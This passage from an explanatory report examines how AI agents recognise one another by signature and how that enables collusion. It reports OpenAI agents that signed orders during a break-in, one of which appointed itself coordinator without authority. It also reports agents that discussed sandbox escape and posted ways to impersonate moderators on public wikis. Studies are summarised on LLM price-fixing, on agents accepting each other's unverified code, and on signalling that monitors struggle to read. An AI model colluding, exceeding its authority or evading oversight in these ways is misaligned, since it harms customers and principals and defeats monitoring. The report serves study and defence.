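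Losing a key would have caused more trouble, because if a reset erased an agent's newly created private key, the agent would have had to post a new public key, and its peers couldn't have told it from an impostor. The 19 keys include one for LD62943C and one posted two hours later for NEWLD62943E. The different last letters suggest two agents with the same task, but the keys alone can't show whether the second was a different agent or the first under a new name.

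Replay was another weakness, because the format that Wijk and colleagues describe doesn't require a nonce or a date.

The signatures also didn't give any agent the right to issue orders. CDA23 made itself a coordinator and wrote the rule about GO messages. OpenAI, which had launched the agents, hadn't given any of them authority over the others or allowed them to communicate.

A registry could have closed some of these gaps. OpenAI started every agent, so it could in principle have named each one and registered a key for it at launch, much as SPIFFE gives a credential to a running program. OpenAI had no reason to do this for agents it wanted to keep apart, but a company running an authorised team of agents could do it.

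| Question for the receiver | Keys the agents posted themselves | Keys the operator registers at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Did the holder of this key sign the message? | Yes, if the receiver checks | Yes, if the receiver checks |
| Is this the agent that used the name before? | Only back to the first key | Yes, back to launch |
| Is a replacement key genuine? | No way to tell | The operator can confirm it |
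| Is this a copy of an old order? | Only a nonce, date or sequence number would show it | Only a nonce, date or sequence number would show it |
| May the sender give this order? | No record of permissions | Only if the registry records permissions |

Like an authorisation server, a registry is a single point of failure. It also has to be set up in advance, whereas the agents on the board had a working scheme within minutes and needed nobody's permission. Registered keys would help human investigators too. Wijk and colleagues had to search transcripts to find out who wrote each message, and a signature under a key registered at launch would have pointed them to the right agent.

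### Thousands of names on public wikis

Other agents had been leaving messages for one another on public wikis since May 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the investigation that Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September. The agents seem to have been working on timed research tasks and sharing the answers. Many of their posts were on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers.

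News reports give different totals. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. According to TechSpot, the investigators reconstructed about 18,000 posts but published a dataset of 14,666 edits and 3,103 names. By either count, each name appears on about five posts on average. The agents on the July board averaged more than fifty messages each, so peers there had a much better chance to learn what to expect from a name.

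Roughly half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, according to Fortune (2026). Such names are weak evidence of who ran the agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that server logs point to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This fits the names but doesn't prove that OpenAI ran the agents, because Azure has many other customers. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed sources say OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. If the sources are right, that is stronger evidence than a name or a network address.

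Ars Technica reports that some agents also posted possible ways to impersonate the site's moderators. A false moderator could have done more harm than a false peer, since moderators can remove pages.

The unusual names helped outsiders find more of the agents' messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search for the names and for phrases the agents reused. Within hours of the first news report, he was sharing sites the report hadn't mentioned. This method is less reliable now that the names are public, because a hoaxer could post under similar ones. Investigators therefore need other evidence before they attribute a new find to the same agents.

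### AI agents as investigators

Wijk and colleagues also used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis of the July board, because most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The team checked what they could by hand but still relied heavily on the model's reports. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while, and the team expects that others remain. The reports also tended to reflect the viewpoint of whichever agent the model was reading about, which could make the group of agents look better organised or less deceptive than it was.

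About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a further problem with using it as an investigator. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

*How good are slop-vestigators?* later tested how well AI agents could repeat the wiki investigation. The best models recovered up to 51% of the findings, which gives some idea of how much such an investigation can miss. OpenAI's models were less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from a company's internal systems, even when the testers altered the data to make the agents look like Anthropic's, so the bias doesn't seem to be simply a matter of protecting OpenAI. These results don't transfer directly to the July investigation, because people chose its questions and checked some of the answers.

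The number of signed messages is among the firmer findings. An AI agent tested each possible signature against the 19 keys, and the test has a definite answer that anyone with the messages could confirm. The true number could be higher, because the search may have missed signatures from agents that used slightly different formats. The count also leaves out signatures that failed the test, so it doesn't show whether anyone tried to forge one, though Wijk and colleagues describe no such attempt.

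Much less is known about why signing began. CDA23's transcript was not in the first set OpenAI provided, and the team had no time to look for it when a fuller set arrived. They believe CDA23 mainly wanted agents to be able to prove their identity when giving orders, which fits its rule about GO messages. Without seeing its reasoning, they can't tell whether it was guarding against another accident or suspected a hostile peer.

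## Recognition and collusion

Many of the agents on the July 2026 message board were taking part in a break-in when they began signing their orders. Signatures can keep impostors out of a harmful group as well as a clinic's payment system, so better recognition between agents doesn't necessarily make anyone else safer.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests of their principals or of third parties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) follows an earlier classification that lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as core ways that groups of agents fail.

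The messages may look similar in either case. If the clinic's purchasing agent and payment agent share information to speed up an order, the clinic gains. If they agree to skip the check on new bank accounts, they put their own principal at risk. If two suppliers' sales agents share their planned prices, both suppliers may gain while the clinic pays more.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure collusion in teams with a shared goal. It compares the whole team's score under normal conditions with its score when some members may be coordinating separately, and defines those members as collusive if their choices lower the team's score by at least a set amount. An auditor using this definition doesn't have to guess what the agents intended, but has to know which agents to suspect and may mistake a shared error for an agreement.

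Collusion among self-interested agents lasts only if members do better inside the arrangement than outside it. They also need some way to settle on the same plan, notice and punish members who cheat, and stop outsiders from undoing the plan.

### How recognition helps a group enforce a bargain

Suppose sales agents for several suppliers agree to keep the price of gloves high. If they can recognise one another reliably, they can pass business to each other, refuse to deal with newcomers and remember who broke the agreement. The Southampton teams used only a fixed code to tell members, whom they favoured, from outsiders, whom they punished.

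The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier show how much recognition enforcement needs. A member that defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the others recognise it afterwards and defect against it from then on, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Let *r* be the probability that they recognise it and *n* the average number of rounds still to come. Cheating brings no gain if 2*rn* is at least 2, or

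*rn* ≥ 1.

If nine more rounds are expected, a one-in-nine chance of recognition (*r*) is enough to deter cheating. But if a cheater can always return under a new name, *r* is zero and the threat of punishment has no effect.

Companies that fix prices can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they have to enforce it themselves. A public registry of agents with permanent keys would make that easier, because it would stop cheats from changing their names. It would also help investigators, since an agent that signs a promise to fix prices leaves evidence that its operator would find hard to disown.

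### High prices without an identity signal

The enforcement argument requires members to know who cheated, but they may not need an identity signal to find out. In a market with two sellers and public prices, each seller knows who cut the price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested a market in which two agents running on GPT-4 each set one firm's price in each of 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention that the competitor was also an AI. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

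The researchers ran 42 of these markets with two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, where neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. When the instructions repeated the aim of long-run profit, the two firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

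Fear of retaliation partly explained the high prices. The agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods. When the researchers reset a market and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The original experiments are old, but an August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

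Later work shows how much the outcome depends on the market and the software around the model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers, using a small DeepSeek model and ten runs for each market size. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never reached it within 1,000 rounds.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents sell identical goods. In this kind of market, most standard pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of past results, and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differ in several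 ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. Customers in these markets pay more whether or not the sellers have an agreement in the legal sense. Agents that can talk to each other may also propose an agreement openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents in a business simulation and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

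### Models that make the same choice

Agents can also coordinate simply because they are alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, or for giving a different answer from the partner's. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

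| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models chose 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match a partner, so they were doing more than repeating their favourite answers.

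Information about the partner had little effect on the matching rate. The standard instructions described the partner as another language model. Telling the models instead that the partner was an identical copy raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, and telling them it was a person had no significant effect.

Nobody loses when two models name the same city, so these results show only that similar models can coordinate easily. *More than Independent* (2026) studies something closer to collusion, using a game in which copies of one model take a quiz and can all edit the same wiki. The copies are not told that the other players are copies, but they can find the same meeting place because they share default choices. Tests with two copies predict how often groups of up to 16 collude, and collusion is more common when a page already contains examples of it.

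Hiding names and labels wouldn't prevent this kind of coordination. Using different models would reduce it, although even different models matched each other more often than people did.

### Measured collusion

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in teams that had to agree on a joint plan for tasks such as transferring hospital patients or dividing software work. They gave two members of each team a private channel but did not suggest that the pair collude. With 11 of the models, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team, compared with runs without the channel.

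That is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect, chance would still give the pair an advantage with about half of the 19 models, and with 11 or more of them about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, which could help it even without a deal. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint score, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

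The same study had colluding agents try to influence their teammates. Bad advice disguised as help worked more consistently than a false claim to authority, which sometimes backfired.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) examined what keeps collusion going once it has started. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed them to accept only after reading a complete log of that work, but the logs were always too large for the channel between them. The agents earned points for correctly judging whether the other had done the task properly, and this scoring usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both accepted anyway.

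An earlier study by Shi and colleagues found this behaviour in 94% of runs across ten models. Cahyono saved 45 histories in which it had already begun, 15 for each of three models, and continued each one under different conditions:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
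| Penalty for each violation, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and a newcomer replaces one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. In the fourth row, the newcomer always refused, but the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference. When rewards continued and the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The agents had therefore learned to treat a summary from any sender as sufficient evidence, rather than relying on recognising an old partner or a related model.

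This is a mild form of collusion, because the agents were waiving a rule under which they could not have accepted anything. Once the channel could carry complete logs, an agent accepted the other's work in only 2 of 135 cases where it contained deliberate faults. Training can also reduce collusion. *PROVE* (2026) trained agents not to collude when they check each other's work, and cut the collusion rate from 65% to 1% with no detectable loss of task success.

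Agents may also find partners or exchange signals in ways that human monitors struggle to interpret, according to *Who Else Is In?* (2026) and *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026).

### What forgery does to a group

An outsider who forges a group's signal can get benefits the group reserves for its members. A buyer's agent that passed as a supplier could learn the agreed price of gloves, and a rival supplier's agent could use the same information to undercut that price.

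Fear of forgery can damage a group even if nobody has forged anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperating with everyone who shows the signal is worthwhile only while more than a third of signallers are genuine. Members have to act on their estimate of that share. If every signaller is genuine but members believe that only 30% are, they all defect, and each gets 1 point instead of 3.

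Forgers can also turn members against one another. If someone sends a false offer in one supplier's name, the others may punish an innocent member. A member that did cheat can claim that its offer was forged.

This distrust helps customers when the group is fixing prices, but it can also make hospital agents ignore genuine warnings from one another. Weak signals are therefore a poor defence against collusion. They would harm honest teams that need to know who sent a message, but would not hinder the pricing agents, which never used an identity signal.

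### One party with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that others take for separate parties. The attacker doesn't have to imitate anyone, and every identity can have its own valid key.

If nine honest agents make decisions by a three-quarters majority, an attacker with four identities can block any decision, because the honest agents hold only 9 of the 13 votes. With 27 identities, the attacker has three quarters of the votes and can decide everything alone. Methods that tolerate a limited number of traitors fail in a similar way. In Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, ten generals can reach agreement without signatures despite three traitors, but agreement is no longer guaranteed if one traitor controls four of the ten.

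Reputation systems are vulnerable because the identities can praise one another. If a seller has 20 genuine ratings that average 2 out of 5, adding 40 false ratings of 5 raises the average to 4. A seller with a bad record can also abandon its identity and start again under a new one, which resets *r* in the enforcement formula to zero. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes draft Ethereum standards that would let agents carry a reputation between services. This would make a good record more valuable and therefore more tempting to fabricate.

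Sybil identities can make a market look more competitive than it is. The clinic's purchasing agent might collect quotes from three sales agents and choose the cheapest without knowing that one company runs all three. The pricing experiments suggest that more sellers make collusion harder, but if one company controls four of a market's five sellers, the market has only two real competitors.

Charging for each identity helps only if the charge exceeds what an extra identity is worth. Registering an agent cost $0.88 in the AgentDID test, so a thousand identities would cost $880 at that rate. A stronger approach is to count principals instead of agents. On Moltbook, this would have meant about 17,000 owners instead of 1.5 million agents. It requires an issuer that checks who each owner is, though the issuer could still give the owner a different pseudonym in each market. A determined attacker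 could still be counted more than once by registering several companies.

### Who should see identity

To count principals, someone must know who runs each agent. But in the labelling experiment, groups divided when model families were visible, which suggests a reason to keep some information from the agents. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which the orchestrator, the component that assigns work, would know each agent's provider and model, while the agents would see only one another's relevant skills. The orchestrator needs the provider and model to choose agents, find faults and establish responsibility.

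The two sides of this dispute are partly arguing about different information. In the labelling experiment, agents always knew which peer had sent a message, and the researchers hid only the peer's model family. The results therefore give no reason to hide the sender's name or principal. The clinic's payment agent needs to know that an order came from the clinic's own purchasing agent, but it rarely needs to know which company trained that agent's model.

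Del Giudice and colleagues compared labels with no labels, but they didn't test an orchestrator or skill descriptions. Skill descriptions could also divide agents, since even arbitrary colour names split the groups. For example, five agents tagged "legal" and five tagged "finance" may form factions. All the agents in the experiment were trying to cooperate, so the results don't show whether hiding labels would hinder agents that wanted to collude.

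A language-model orchestrator may also judge agents by their labels. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators that could consult four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. Each subagent had a label stating whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the mix of models also changed in the paper's examples.

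They then tried hiding the labels, or keeping them and proving that they were genuine. The tests used one model, Minimax-M3, in three agent frameworks. The table gives scores for the harm left at the end of a task, where higher is worse:

| Labels | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown without proof | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Shown with proof | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |

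Proving that the labels were genuine made the outcome worse in all three frameworks, though only very slightly in OpenClaw. A verified label can make an orchestrator more confident in an agent without making the agent's advice safer. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the study but reduced final harm in only one framework.

One adaptation of the compromise would store identities in ordinary software that checks permissions and keeps records for investigators, and would show the orchestrating model only what it needs to assign work. This would still cover only agents under one operator. The clinic and its supplier have no shared orchestrator, so their agents have to show each other proof of whom they represent.
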